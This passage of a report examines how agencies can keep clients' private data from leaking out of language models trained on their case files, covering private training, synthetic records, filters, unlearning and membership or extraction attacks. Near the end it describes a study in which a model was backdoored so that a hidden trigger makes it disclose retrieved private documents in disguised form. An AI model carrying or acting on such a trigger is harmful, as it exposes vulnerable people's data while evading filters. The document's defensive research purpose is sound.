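Mitchell and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They had a model write unusual but plausible office emails to use as canaries, added 3,000 of them to the Enron emails, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with clipping and a tiny amount of noise. The noise made a large difference, even though the formal guarantee was almost meaningless. The researchers considered leakage worrying if a test caught 75% of members with 25% false alarms. No older type of canary reached that level, but some of their own did, so an auditor using only the older types would have passed the model. They conclude that a clean audit is necessary but often not sufficient, and they recommend formal guarantees as well.

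*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers adapted a 1-billion-parameter model to several collections of text and tried two membership attacks. One attacker compared the model only with its public base version. The stronger attacker had also trained a similar model on other text from the same source. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

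| Attacker and text | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base version only, text unlike the original training data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Public base version only, text like the original training data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Own similar model, text unlike the original training data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Own similar model, text like the original training data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

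Marek and colleagues conclude that sensitive data need a very strict setting, such as an ε below 0.1, but their figures for the stronger attacker are hard to accept as they stand. At ε = 0.1, a correct guarantee with a tiny δ limits the AUC to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 0.525, yet they measured 0.61 and 0.64. Unless the guarantee was faulty, part of that success must come from something other than leakage, such as a difference between the two groups of texts or the way the attacker's own model was trained. The figures at ε = 8 may be too high for the same reason. The calculation for the 5% suspect is better support for a small ε, because it doesn't depend on any particular attack.

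Two models with the same ε can also leak very different amounts. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 models on invented author profiles at ε = 8, changing only the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate. All the models were useful, but some gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others revealed almost nothing about them. Settings that made a model more accurate also tended to make it leak more. The guarantee covered only one example at a time, and the dataset contained several paraphrases of each profile, so the guarantee for any one author was much weaker. An agency that tests one model at ε = 8 and finds it safe therefore can't assume that its next model will be safe at ε = 8, or even at ε = 4.

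### One note, one person, one family

The privacy unit is what the guarantee protects, such as one note, one person or one household. The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ by one such unit. Chua, Huang and colleagues (*Mind the Privacy Unit!*, 2024) point out that most work on language models protects one piece of text at a time, so people with more text in the data get less protection.

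If a guarantee of ε covers one note, the simplest calculation gives a person with k notes a guarantee of k × ε. With ε = 0.1 per note, a client with twenty notes has ε = 2, and a 5% suspicion about that client could rise to 28% instead of 5.5%. With ε = 1 per note, the client has ε = 20, which is no protection in practice. δ also grows, and much faster. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, an ε of 1.99 applied to one medical image, but one patient had 124 images. For that patient, δ came out above 1, so the guarantee ruled out nothing. Tighter calculations for private training give somewhat better figures, but an agency shouldn't quote a per-note ε to a client with many notes.

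Relatives are worse off, because they appear in files that aren't theirs. Suppose an agency does protect each client's whole file at ε = 1, and a woman appears in her own file and in those of her mother, two sisters and a cousin. Her guarantee is then ε = 5, and a 5% suspicion could become 89%. *It's My Data Too* (2025) studies this problem with emails, where one message can contain private information about the sender and everyone who received it. Methods that assign each message to one person don't carry over directly. The developer has to choose the training examples so that nobody appears in too many of them, which requires a list of the people each example concerns. To make that list for case files, somebody would have to work out that "her sister" in one note is the client in another. Protecting whole households would cover some of these links, but not the one to the cousin.

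Differentially private training can protect all of a person's notes together. One method, which Chua and colleagues call user-wise training, samples people instead of notes, averages the gradients from a few of each person's notes, and clips each person's average. Another keeps at most a fixed number of notes per person and adds enough noise to cover all of them. Chua and colleagues tested both on the Enron emails, where half of the senders had two emails or fewer and one had 5,049. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in the text, so lower is better. With a cap on emails per sender, GPT-2's perplexity was 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 34.3 at ε = 1. User-wise training gave similar results. At ε = 1, using ten emails per person was slightly worse than using five, because the harm from the extra noise outweighed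 the benefit of the extra text.

Chua and colleagues also tested the algorithm that is the best available in theory. It removes people whose gradients differ too much from the others', and stops if there is too little agreement. They found its assumptions too restrictive for real data. It would also be a poor fit for an agency whose clients have unusual histories, because it might remove those clients.

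With person-level protection, the relevant count in the noise table is the number of people. The New York outreach organisation has hundreds of thousands of notes, but they concern only several hundred clients. For 500 people, the noise at ε = 1 would be about 75 times as long as the signal. This may be why so few researchers report person-level results for this kind of data. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which trains privately on conversations between doctors and patients, protects individual training examples by default and leaves patient-level protection as an extension that would require more noise or fewer training steps.

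### What private training costs in accuracy

Differential privacy reduces a model's performance by an amount that varies widely with the task and the size of the dataset. In the German hospital study, Szep and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on three datasets, with and without privacy. Their measures run from 0 to 1 but aren't comparable across rows, so the last column gives the share of ordinary fine-tuning's improvement that private training kept.

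| Task | Documents | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private, ε = 6 | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a follow-up plan from a discharge letter | 26,306 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 92% |
| Classify invented financial documents | about 30,000 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 84% |
| Extract facts from pathology reports | 2,553 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 46% |

The set of pathology reports is the closest in size to what a small organisation has, and private training on it lost more than half of the benefit. These guarantees also apply per document rather than per patient.

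Szep and colleagues report that private training cut one kind of name leakage by over 60%, the largest reduction of any method they tried on the discharge letters. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it refers to the untargeted count, which consists mostly of ordinary German names. The private model's count was well below that of the original model, which had never trained on the letters, so much of the reduction must come from the private model writing fewer names of any kind.

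The targeted test, which supplied the first letter, is better evidence. Averaged over several training runs, the model reproduced 46 names after ordinary fine-tuning and 27 after private fine-tuning. The original model reproduced 25, so private training prevented nearly all of the increase from fine-tuning, though Szep and colleagues describe the result as a reduction of only about 40%. Private training made little difference in an 8-billion-parameter model (50 names against 48), but ordinary fine-tuning hadn't raised that model's count above its original 83.

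In the same paper, the researchers call private training unstable. It often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and more time, and the models sometimes produced repetitive text. Yet when the researchers repeated the discharge-letter runs, task performance varied less with private training than with the other three methods they compared, and they describe it as the most stable. Most likely, good settings are hard to find but give steady results once found. The researchers also found that two methods applied after training often struck a better balance between privacy and accuracy.

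Private models also make more things up, which accuracy scores can hide. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on their mixture of Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on the new topics, and checked what share of its claims were true. On articles about recent AI products, 32.9% of the original model's claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 37.7% and private training at ε = 16 raised it to 33.8%, but training at ε = 8 brought no gain, with 31.6% correct. On science articles, where the original model already knew much of the subject, ordinary fine-tuning brought a small gain, and private training kept over a third of it. The researchers attribute the errors partly to the noise, which spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

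They also tested how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it, using the small GPT-2 and invented statements about the capitals of invented places. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned nothing. The training set had only a few hundred sentences, so larger datasets should do better, but many charities have no more than that. Failing to learn a client's name is the aim, but a drafting assistant may then fill the gap with an invented name or address.

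*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, rather than only during fine-tuning. Anyone can download its weights. The guarantee is ε = 2 with a δ of about 1 in 9 billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, each with a batch of about 518,000 sequences, which is far beyond what any aid organisation could manage. The team prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, but found some in every earlier Gemma model they tested.

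In return, VaultGemma is much weaker than its ordinary counterpart, Gemma 3. It correctly answered 52% of a set of easy science questions and 11% of a set of trivia questions, while Gemma 3 answered 71% and 40%. Its developers compare it with ordinary models from about five years earlier. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of a privately trained model in September 2026, and there seems to be no public successor.

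An agency might want to start from a model pretrained with differential privacy, such as VaultGemma, because private fine-tuning protects only the agency's own records. Whatever the original model memorized from the web stays in it, including anything about refugees in leaked documents or news reports. But the agency would have to accept VaultGemma's weaknesses, and the model's guarantee doesn't cover a person who appears in many training sequences.

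Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024) indirectly tested the effect of differential privacy on child-protection records in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*. A classifier scored 0.86 when trained on real case notes and 0.80 when trained on artificial notes from a model without privacy protection. The scores were 0.69 and 0.65 when the artificial notes came from models trained with differential privacy at ε = 8 and ε = 4.

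### Who loses most accuracy

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more for small groups. The noise is the same size whether a pattern comes from 20 records or 20,000, so it obscures the smaller group's pattern first. Clipping adds to the effect because unusual records tend to produce the longest gradients, which are shortened the most. Feldman's theory that models need some memorization to handle rare cases also predicts this uneven loss.

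The best-known evidence that differential privacy reduces accuracy unevenly is *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019). They found that private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups and widened the gap between how well a model classified lighter and darker faces.

Later researchers have questioned whether this is inevitable. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen and colleagues, 2024) found that private training widened the gaps between groups under the usual training objective, but narrowed them when the objective prioritized the worst-served group. *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (Santana de Oliveira and colleagues) found that the gaps mostly shrank or barely changed if developers chose a model design suited to private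 training. Both results are encouraging, but neither removes the basic limit. If only three families speak a language, a model that can't depend much on any one family can't learn much about the three.

Memorizing people's records can also make a model less accurate for those people. For *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on random halves of patients' older medical records, then tested them on the same patients' later ones. Models that had trained on a patient's own history tended to predict that the patient's health was unchanged. When patients came back with a new illness, those models missed it more often than models that had never trained on their records. Most of the shifts in predictions were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. Welfare agencies reassess the same households year after year, and a model trained on a family's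 old records could similarly miss that the family is no longer safe or solvent. A strict person-level guarantee would limit this error because it limits how much anyone's old file can change the model.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of having their own records in the training data. It does not hide what the records show collectively, for example that 90 interviews mentioned deserters in Tessarin. Marelli recommends the technique to humanitarian organisations to protect "individual and group privacy", but among groups it protects only very small ones. A family of four with ε = 0.5 each has a joint guarantee of ε = 2, while for 90 villagers the joint ε is 45, which gives no protection. Marelli also warns that an armed party could use even aggregated data to target people, and no choice of ε for individuals would prevent that.

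Details that recur in many people's files have the same weakness. A shelter's address might appear in 200 women's notes, and a man who guides families across a border might be named in 40 interviews. Person-level protection covers the women and the families but not the shelter or the guide. An agency could remove such details by hand before training, since they are few and staff know them. It would need to look for them deliberately, because software that searches for clients' names would miss the shelter's address.

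The guarantee also applies only to the trained model. It does not protect the case files on the agency's server, which an intruder can read in full. It does not cover the examples that staff prepared for training, any trial model trained without noise, or the logs of what colleagues typed into the finished tool. If a caseworker pastes a client's file into a privately trained assistant, differential privacy does not protect that file.

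## Can synthetic records stand in for real ones?

An agency could train its models on synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble real ones, instead of hiding details in real records. The usual method is to fine-tune a model, known as the generator, on the real files inside the agency's own network and have it write thousands of notes about people who don't exist. The agency then trains its final model on these notes, or gives them to an outside developer, and restricts access to the originals.

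Synthetic records appeal most to organisations without technical staff. Ramesh and colleagues, in their 2024 study of child-protection notes, point out that such agencies often have to share data with contractors or researchers to get software built. Redacted notes don't always work for this. For example, developers can't use notes without phone numbers to build a tool that finds the numbers of relatives who might take in a child, but synthetic notes can contain invented ones. Synthetic notes are also easier to check than a model, because staff can read them before sharing them. An attacker who steals the notes can't query them for more information, as they could with a model.

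The generator is as sensitive as any other model fine-tuned on raw case files, so an agency that released it along with the synthetic notes would gain no privacy protection from using them.

### How a real detail can get into an invented note

Suppose an agency wants to generate synthetic asylum interviews from files that include the chemistry teacher's. If it fine-tunes a model on her transcript, the model may memorize sentences and repeat them in an interview with somebody else. If staff instead show an existing model three real interviews and ask for a fourth, it may copy from the examples. If they give it only statistics, such as how many applicants taught at a girls' school, it may invent such a teacher only because she is in the files. Even under another name, her story would identify her to anyone from her town, as a redacted transcript would.

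Zhao and Field measured the first two kinds of copying with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. When they showed a small model three real judgments and asked for another, half of the synthetic judgments contained at least one direct identifier from the examples. They then gave the model a list of invented names and blocked it from writing the real ones. They also fine-tuned a model to write judgments around invented names, with a training rule that discouraged it from learning the real ones. The table compares these methods with private fine-tuning. The wording score, from 0 to 1, measures how many two-word sequences a synthetic judgment shares with the real text. The last column shows how well a new model trained on the synthetic judgments predicted real ones (lower is better).

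| Method | Results with a real identifier | Shared wording | Perplexity on real judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three real examples in the prompt | 50% | 0.39 | 11.7 |
| The same, with invented names supplied and real ones blocked | 0% | 0.34 | 12.0 |
| Fine-tuning with invented names | 2.6% | 0.01 | 10.2 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 1.6% | 0.06 | 12.8 |

Blocking the names removed every one of them but left most of the copied wording, so a reader who knew the case might still recognise it. Fine-tuning with invented names produced the most useful text and copied the least, but slightly more of its outputs contained a real name than with private fine-tuning. Because the judgments are public, some of the names may already have been in the original model's training data. The methods that use invented names also give no guaranteed limit on how much privacy any one person might lose.

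### A test on child-protection notes

Ramesh and colleagues had 3.1 million notes from an American county's human services department, written between about 2010 and 2020, with the families' names still in them. The notes stayed on one secure server, which limited the size of model the researchers could use. They used an adapter to fine-tune a model with only 1.3 billion parameters on about 89,000 of the notes. Each note was labeled as one of five types, such as an investigation or a transport contact, so that they could generate notes of a given type. They generated about 30,000 synthetic notes.

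To find out whether the synthetic notes were useful, the researchers trained a classifier on them to recognise the five types and tested it on 4,949 real notes. They also trained a model to work out which names and pronouns in a note refer to the same person. The last column of the table shows how many distinct phrases made up of a real name or organisation and one to four neighbouring words reappeared in the synthetic notes.

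| Training notes | Recognising the type of note (F1) | Working out who is who (F1) | Real phrases that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.86 | 0.64 | |
| Synthetic, no privacy protection | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4,970 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 1,555 |
| Synthetic, ε = 4 | 0.65 | not reported | 1,434 |

Private training made the synthetic notes considerably less useful for the first task. The researchers found that the connection between a note's text and its label was often subtle, and they think the noise added during training hid it further. Private training caused no measurable loss in the second task, where the synthetic notes were worse than real ones with or without privacy, probably because a small model writes muddled notes. In the study's hospital data, a 7-billion-parameter model that only saw examples in its prompt wrote text that was better for this task. Today's larger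 models would probably narrow the gap between synthetic and real notes, but they would not remove the loss caused by the noise.

Private training cut the number of reappearing phrases by about two thirds, and lowering ε from 8 to 4 made little further difference. The researchers also tracked eight real names by hand. Most became rarer in the private synthetic notes, but a few did not, even at ε = 4. Without privacy protection, some names appeared more often in the synthetic notes than in the real ones.

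### Why a private generator still wrote real names

These results are consistent with differential privacy, which limits how much one note can change the output but doesn't rule out a name appearing in it. The researchers' explanations for the leaks all involve causes that this limit doesn't cover.

One possible reason real names appeared in the synthetic notes is that the privacy guarantee covered a single note, while a child or parent may appear in hundreds. Another is that many people in a county share a first name or surname, so the generator can learn each part from a different family and combine them. The original model could also produce many names before it was fine-tuned. A generator that writes 30,000 notes about American families will produce some real clients' names by chance, just as the German models produced real patients' names. Finding out how many of the names came from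 a given family's file would require a second generator trained without that family's notes, which the study did not have.

The study's tests with canaries, which are invented details planted in the training notes, suggest that the protection worked as designed. The researchers planted an invented email address 100 times and ranked it against 10,000 candidates. It came first in the ordinary generator and 5,301st in the private one, compared with 5,881st when they had not planted it. This result rests on one email address, and the researchers warn that the choice of candidates can skew the ranks. An invented name showed no clear pattern, with or without privacy.

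A real client's name in a synthetic note is a problem for an agency even if it appears by coincidence, because a hostile party can't tell that it wasn't leaked. Staff could search the notes for every name on the client list and delete the matches, but strictly, this would fall outside the guarantee because it uses the list. If a common local surname never occurs in 30,000 notes, its absence suggests that a client has that name. It is safer to replace every name in the synthetic notes with one from a public list.

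### Invented case histories from a housing agency

Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, took a different approach in November 2026. They worked with 63,142 notes on 1,682 clients of an American agency that helps people find and keep housing. They wanted to invent whole case histories, because the value of case notes lies largely in how a person's situation changes over months or years. Their method has four steps:

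1. Software replaced names, organisations, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders.
2. A language model with 32 billion parameters turned each note into a form with 40 fields, such as housing status, services provided and people contacted.
3. A program measured how often each value occurred and how values changed from one note to the next, then drew complete histories for 87 invented clients.
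4. GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, wrote 3,137 notes from the invented histories.

The first three steps ran on local or university computers. The researchers sent the company the invented histories and, to get the style right, included a few redacted real notes in each request, from a pool of 146. They read all 146 and found no leftover identifiers, but the stories in those notes were real.

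To measure usefulness, the researchers trained a classifier to name a client's most urgent need from a list of 18 and tested it on real notes. Training on their synthetic notes gave 83% of the score from training on real notes. Training on notes that GPT-5.2 wrote from a one-line description, without any of the agency's statistics or examples, gave 51%. However, the first set had 1,895 notes and the second had 162. When both sets had 162, the figures were 56% and 51%. The more elaborate method was better in all ten repetitions, but most of the gap between 83% and 51% may come from the number of notes, and GPT-5.2 could easily have written more.

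The same local model that filled in the forms also labelled the real notes, which could favour the synthetic ones. When one of the researchers labelled 250 real notes by hand, the ratio was 84%, so this bias seems small.

### Privacy without a guarantee

Lin and colleagues did not use differential privacy. They ran three checks on the finished notes instead:

- **Copying.** Of about 210,000 distinct ten-word sequences in the synthetic notes, 13 also occurred in the real ones. All were stock phrases, mostly about phone messages and bus passes.
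- **Membership.** They tested whether the real notes that had served as style examples were closer to the synthetic notes than other real notes were. The AUC was 0.48 for the facts and 0.53 for the wording, which is about the same as guessing.
- **Uniqueness.** They looked for invented clients whose combination of circumstances fitted exactly one real client. There was one among the 87, or 1.1%, compared with 4 to 6% when they ran the same search on real clients.

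The membership result covers only 127 notes, and it does not show whether someone could tell that a particular client's file had influenced the statistics. The attack was also simple, and the researchers left stronger attacks for later work.

Without a formal privacy guarantee, the only evidence that synthetic notes protect people is that attacks on them have failed. A better attack may succeed after an agency has published the notes and can no longer recall them. If a client asked how much the notes could reveal, the agency would also have no number to give.

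Even so, this design may protect people better in practice than the child-protection generator did with its guarantee of ε = 8 per note. A form with fixed options has no field for a brother arrested at his wedding, so most of what makes a person recognisable never reaches the generator. The weak point is the use of 146 real notes as style examples, which an agency could avoid by having staff write the examples themselves. The researchers don't treat the generated notes as harmless either, and release them only to people they have individually approved, for noncommercial research.

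Agencies that produce synthetic notes need a routine way to check them. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that measures how well models trained on the synthetic text work, whether they work equally well for different groups, how often real names recur and how natural the text is. It also has a viewer that shows a synthetic note beside the most similar real notes and any real notes that contain the same name. A caseworker can then check whether a repeated name belongs to a client or to a judge whose name is public. The agency has to run the viewer internally because it needs the real notes. The toolkit leaves out membership tests because its developers wanted to measure what the text reveals rather than how a model responds to attack. Even with a good result, outsiders might still be able to work out whose files the agency used.

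### When a model trains on generated text

Akkus and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model only on generated text, which developers often assume is safe, can expose the model's original training data to membership tests. They also tested whether it helps an attacker extract email addresses. They gave a 12-billion-parameter model the openings of 2,220 Enron emails and had it write the rest. They then fine-tuned smaller models from the same family on the generated emails and asked them for the addresses of 1,000 people. The smallest model gave 36 correct addresses before fine-tuning and 52 afterwards, and the largest gave 48 before and 58 afterwards.

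The researchers believe that the generated emails, which contained over 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, revived the models' memory of the real emails in their original training data. That can't fully explain the increase, because success also rose for some prompts when the researchers replaced the names and addresses with invented ones, which the models could not have memorized earlier. The models may have learned how companies build addresses, especially as the test accepted near matches. Some details may also have passed through the generated text into the fine-tuned models, because the people in the test came from the emails that the researchers had used to prompt that text. An aid agency would worry most about this route, but the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from it.

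The figures are also worst cases, because the researchers searched for the training settings that leaked most. Still, an agency should test a model trained on synthetic notes the same way as one trained on real notes. If the original model's web training data included a leaked list of refugees, fine-tuning on realistic invented interviews could make that list easier to extract, though nobody seems to have tested this.

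### Who is missing

Synthetic notes tend to describe common cases and leave out unusual ones. Lin and colleagues summarised each client's history as 33 numbers and counted a real client as covered if a synthetic client was about as similar to them as real clients typically are to their nearest match. Among clients with more than one note, the 54 synthetic clients covered 4.3% of the real ones. A random sample of 54 real clients covered 18.6% of the rest, so the small number of synthetic clients doesn't fully explain their low coverage. For clients with a single note, the synthetic records did almost as well as real ones (26% against 32%).

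The synthetic notes also lacked many of the details that connect events in a client's history. About 42% of the real forms recorded contact with someone else about the client, such as a landlord or doctor, compared with 7% of the synthetic ones.

The classifier trained on real notes found 31 of the 37 real test notes in which domestic violence or safety was the main need, while the one trained on synthetic notes found 18. Of eight notes about childcare or family, the first found three and the second found none. These are small numbers, but a tool that misses about half the domestic violence cases would be dangerous in a shelter's intake office.

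Private training makes the problem worse. Ramesh and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten most common diagnoses in hospital notes. At ε = 8, its score fell by 0.16 when every diagnosis in every record counted equally and by 0.27 when each of the ten categories counted equally, so it must have fallen most for the less common diagnoses. The classifier also found a larger share of diagnoses for some racial or ethnic groups than for others. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 20 percentage points with real training notes, 23 with ordinary synthetic notes and 30 with private synthetic notes. This comparison left out groups with 100 or fewer test records, for which one would expect the worst results. The researchers did not make the comparison for the child-protection notes because each case involves several people.

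Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose k people in the files share an unusual detail, and each has a person-level guarantee of ε. If δ is small enough to ignore, the chance that the detail appears anywhere in the synthetic notes has a limit:

$$\Pr[\text{appears} \mid k \text{ people have it}] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{appears} \mid \text{nobody has it}]$$

The table assumes that the generator would have a 0.1% chance of inventing the detail by itself.

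| People who share the detail | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2% | no limit |
| 5 | 1.2% | 15% | no limit |
| 10 | 15% | no limit | no limit |

If three people in the files fled the same little-known militia, synthetic notes generated under differential privacy with ε = 1 have at most a 2% chance of mentioning it. That protects the three people, but anyone using the notes to plan services is unlikely to learn that the militia exists. The limit applies to any method with the same guarantee, so a better generator cannot avoid this trade-off. Methods without a guarantee can cover rare cases better, but only by letting a few people's files influence the result more.

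The limit matters less for needs that are rare in one agency's files but well known elsewhere, because a large model's training text already covers subjects such as domestic violence. Lin and colleagues generated 30 more clients, weighted towards the two needs that the classifier had missed most. After these were added to its training data, the classifier found 23 of the 37 domestic violence notes instead of 18, and three of the eight childcare notes, as many as the classifier trained on real notes. An agency can do the same for any need that its staff can name in advance.

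In a separate follow-up, the researchers improved their method for generating invented histories. Coverage of real clients with 2 to 20 notes rose from 3.7% to 9.1%, but classifiers trained on the resulting notes did not consistently improve. The invented clients also became more similar to real ones, and the follow-up does not establish whether the notes remained as private.

All eight social workers who reviewed the housing agency's synthetic notes approved of using them to train new staff, but none approved of using them in decisions about real clients. An agency that builds a screening tool from synthetic notes should at least test it on real ones. A synthetic test set would probably lack the same unusual cases as the training set, so the test would not detect any failure to identify those clients.

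## What other safeguards are there, and how is a model tested before release?

Redaction, private training and synthetic records all limit what a model can learn about a person. An agency can also limit what people get out of a finished model, though most of these limits work only while the agency controls the model.

### Filtering the answers

An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. The simplest kind searches the reply for items on a list of secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), such a filter stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. An attacker's wording may trick a model into revealing a secret, but it has no effect on a filter that only looks for fixed strings in the reply. An agency could give the filter its clients' names, phone numbers and registration numbers.

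A list works less well for people than for passwords. A filter that looks for "Yusuf" lets "Youssouf" through, and the chemistry teacher's story contains nothing that would be on the list. The filter can also reveal who the clients are. If the tool blocks a reply only when it contains a client's name, somebody can ask it to repeat a series of names and see which ones it refuses. To prevent this, the agency would have to block every personal name, including those of people it has never met, and the tool could then no longer draft letters.

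A second language model can look for sensitive content that no list covers. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a model deleted details that fell outside a stated scope from finished answers. On 84 tasks with privacy limits, the average completion rate rose from 21% to 55%, because leaving out unrelated details counted towards completing the task. But the filter caused more refusals on ordinary tasks, and it needed an explicit statement of what each answer could disclose, which few caseworkers would have time to write.

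### Limiting access to the model

An agency can hide token probabilities so that users see only text. This removes the easiest ways to score whether a record was in the training data, but not all of them. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing text-only tests did poorly on models' original training data but were highly effective on fine-tuning data. The paper's own test estimates the hidden probabilities from how close in meaning the model's words are to the real text, and it did about as well as probability-based tests on five open models. The older text-only tests use the same kind of consistency in a model's replies that Zhu and Yang measured for named people.

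Limits on the number of queries mainly stop bulk extraction. At 100 queries a day, one account would need more than six years to make the 230,000 attempts that Hayes and colleagues estimated for their easiest text. But an attacker who only wants to know about one person needs far fewer. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes a membership test that needs only five queries to a retrieval system.

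Neither limit applies to anyone with a copy of the weights. An agency can keep the model on its own machines and give partners a login instead of a copy. This prevents partners from copying the model or comparing it with the public base version, but it doesn't protect against a raid, an insider or a court order.

Running a model locally also doesn't guarantee that nobody has tampered with it. In *RAGLeak* (2026), researchers altered a model so that a hidden trigger made it write out retrieved documents in disguised form. In one example, the user asked for the dates of a golf tournament, and the retrieval program supplied an email that also contained a home or office address and several phone numbers. The normal reply gave only the dates, but with the trigger, an attacker could decode most of the email from the reply. A filter that searches for known phone numbers would probably miss the disguised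 ones, so an agency should only use models from a source it trusts.

### Unlearning

Suppose a client asks an agency to remove her file after it has trained a model on it. The agency can retrain without her file, which removes its direct influence completely. Retraining a large model from scratch is far too expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to make it forget chosen records. Many methods run training in reverse. They raise the loss on the set F of records to forget, while limiting the damage d on a set K of records to keep:

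$$\max_\theta\ \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{z\in F}\ell(\theta;z)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{z\in K}d(\theta;z)$$

The number λ sets how much the damage counts.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning methods erase information or only hide it. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model until it could recite them all. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the details. With one method, the model gave nonsense when asked for the postcodes it was meant to forget. But when the researchers limited its output to letters and digits and always picked the least probable one, they recovered 97% of the postcode information.

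This works because unlearning pushed the right answer to the bottom of the model's ranking, where it is as easy to find as at the top. The same technique recovered nothing from a model that had never trained on the forgotten details. The 97% figure is less reliable than it sounds, since the postcode test covered only five people and the score counts matching characters. But three of the five unlearning methods failed in this way for all four kinds of detail. A fourth method taught the model to reply that it didn't know. When the researchers restricted the model's answers to possible years of birth, the share it appeared to have forgotten fell from 82% to 3%.

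The fifth method, negative preference optimization, resisted recovery better, though a more thorough search still did better than guessing. The settings that resisted recovery generally also damaged the model's other abilities.

To run a model on an office computer, staff often compress it by storing each weight with less precision, which may weaken unlearning without their noticing. *DurableUn* (2026) found that compression could bring back removed information. Hu, Tian and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little private information, and that the choice of which tokens to read off mattered much more. The findings may differ because of the kind of information involved, but an agency should test the compressed version if that is the one it will use.

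Most aid agencies can avoid unlearning. An adapter trained on a few thousand notes takes little compute to retrain from the public base model, and retraining without the deleted file leaves nothing of it to recover. But retraining can change the risk for the people whose records remain.

### Four defences on the same hospital letters

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three other defences on the German discharge letters. All three use a set of names that the model should not reveal:

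- **Unlearning.** After fine-tuning, they trained the model on its own predictions with the scores of the chosen names lowered. This is gentler than raising the loss.
- **Regularization.** They applied the same correction during fine-tuning, in alternation with ordinary training.
- **Preference training.** After fine-tuning, they showed the model pairs of passages, one with real names and one with placeholders, and trained it to prefer the placeholders.

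The next table shows how many names the model reproduced in the targeted test that supplied the first letter. Task quality measures how closely the model's follow-up plans resemble the real ones. For the small model, the figures for ordinary fine-tuning and the first three defences are averages over three to five training runs. All other figures come from single runs.

| Training | Task quality, 1 billion parameters | Names reproduced, 1 billion | Task quality, 8 billion | Names reproduced, 8 billion |
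|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.52 | 25 | 0.40 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 46 | 0.74 | 48 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.70 | 27 | 0.72 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29 | 0.64 | 51 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 31 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Regularization | 0.68 | 6,841 | not tested | not tested |

The three working defences all brought the small model's count close to the original model's, and the differences between them were about as large as the variation between runs. The defences hardly changed the number of different people exposed, which averaged 13 or 14 with or without a defence. The count fell mostly because the defended models repeated the same names less often.

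In the large model, only preference training made a real difference. It cut the count from 48 to 3, well below the 83 of a model that had never trained on the letters. That suggests the model learned to avoid writing names in general, and it may still have the information in its weights. The method that taught a model to say it didn't know had a similar aim, but it failed when Hu, Tian and colleagues looked past the refusal. Nobody seems to have tried the same on Szep and colleagues' model, so preference training is a good defence against someone who can only log in and use the model, but it is unproven against someone who steals the weights.

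Each of the other safeguards has a weakness. Private training sharply reduced quality on the small set of pathology reports. Unlearning depends on the quality and size of the list of names, and it erased about 30% of the large model's gains from fine-tuning. Regularization made the leak far worse, which Szep and colleagues attribute to its two conflicting training goals. Combining private training with preference training didn't help much either. When the researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt without giving the first letter, the combination reproduced 107 names, compared with 42 for preference training alone.

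### Why a safe result may not last

A model that passes a test today may fail it after more training, even on data unrelated to the people at risk. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on it. They paused training ten times, each time sending the model 25,000 short prompts and counting the addresses in its output.

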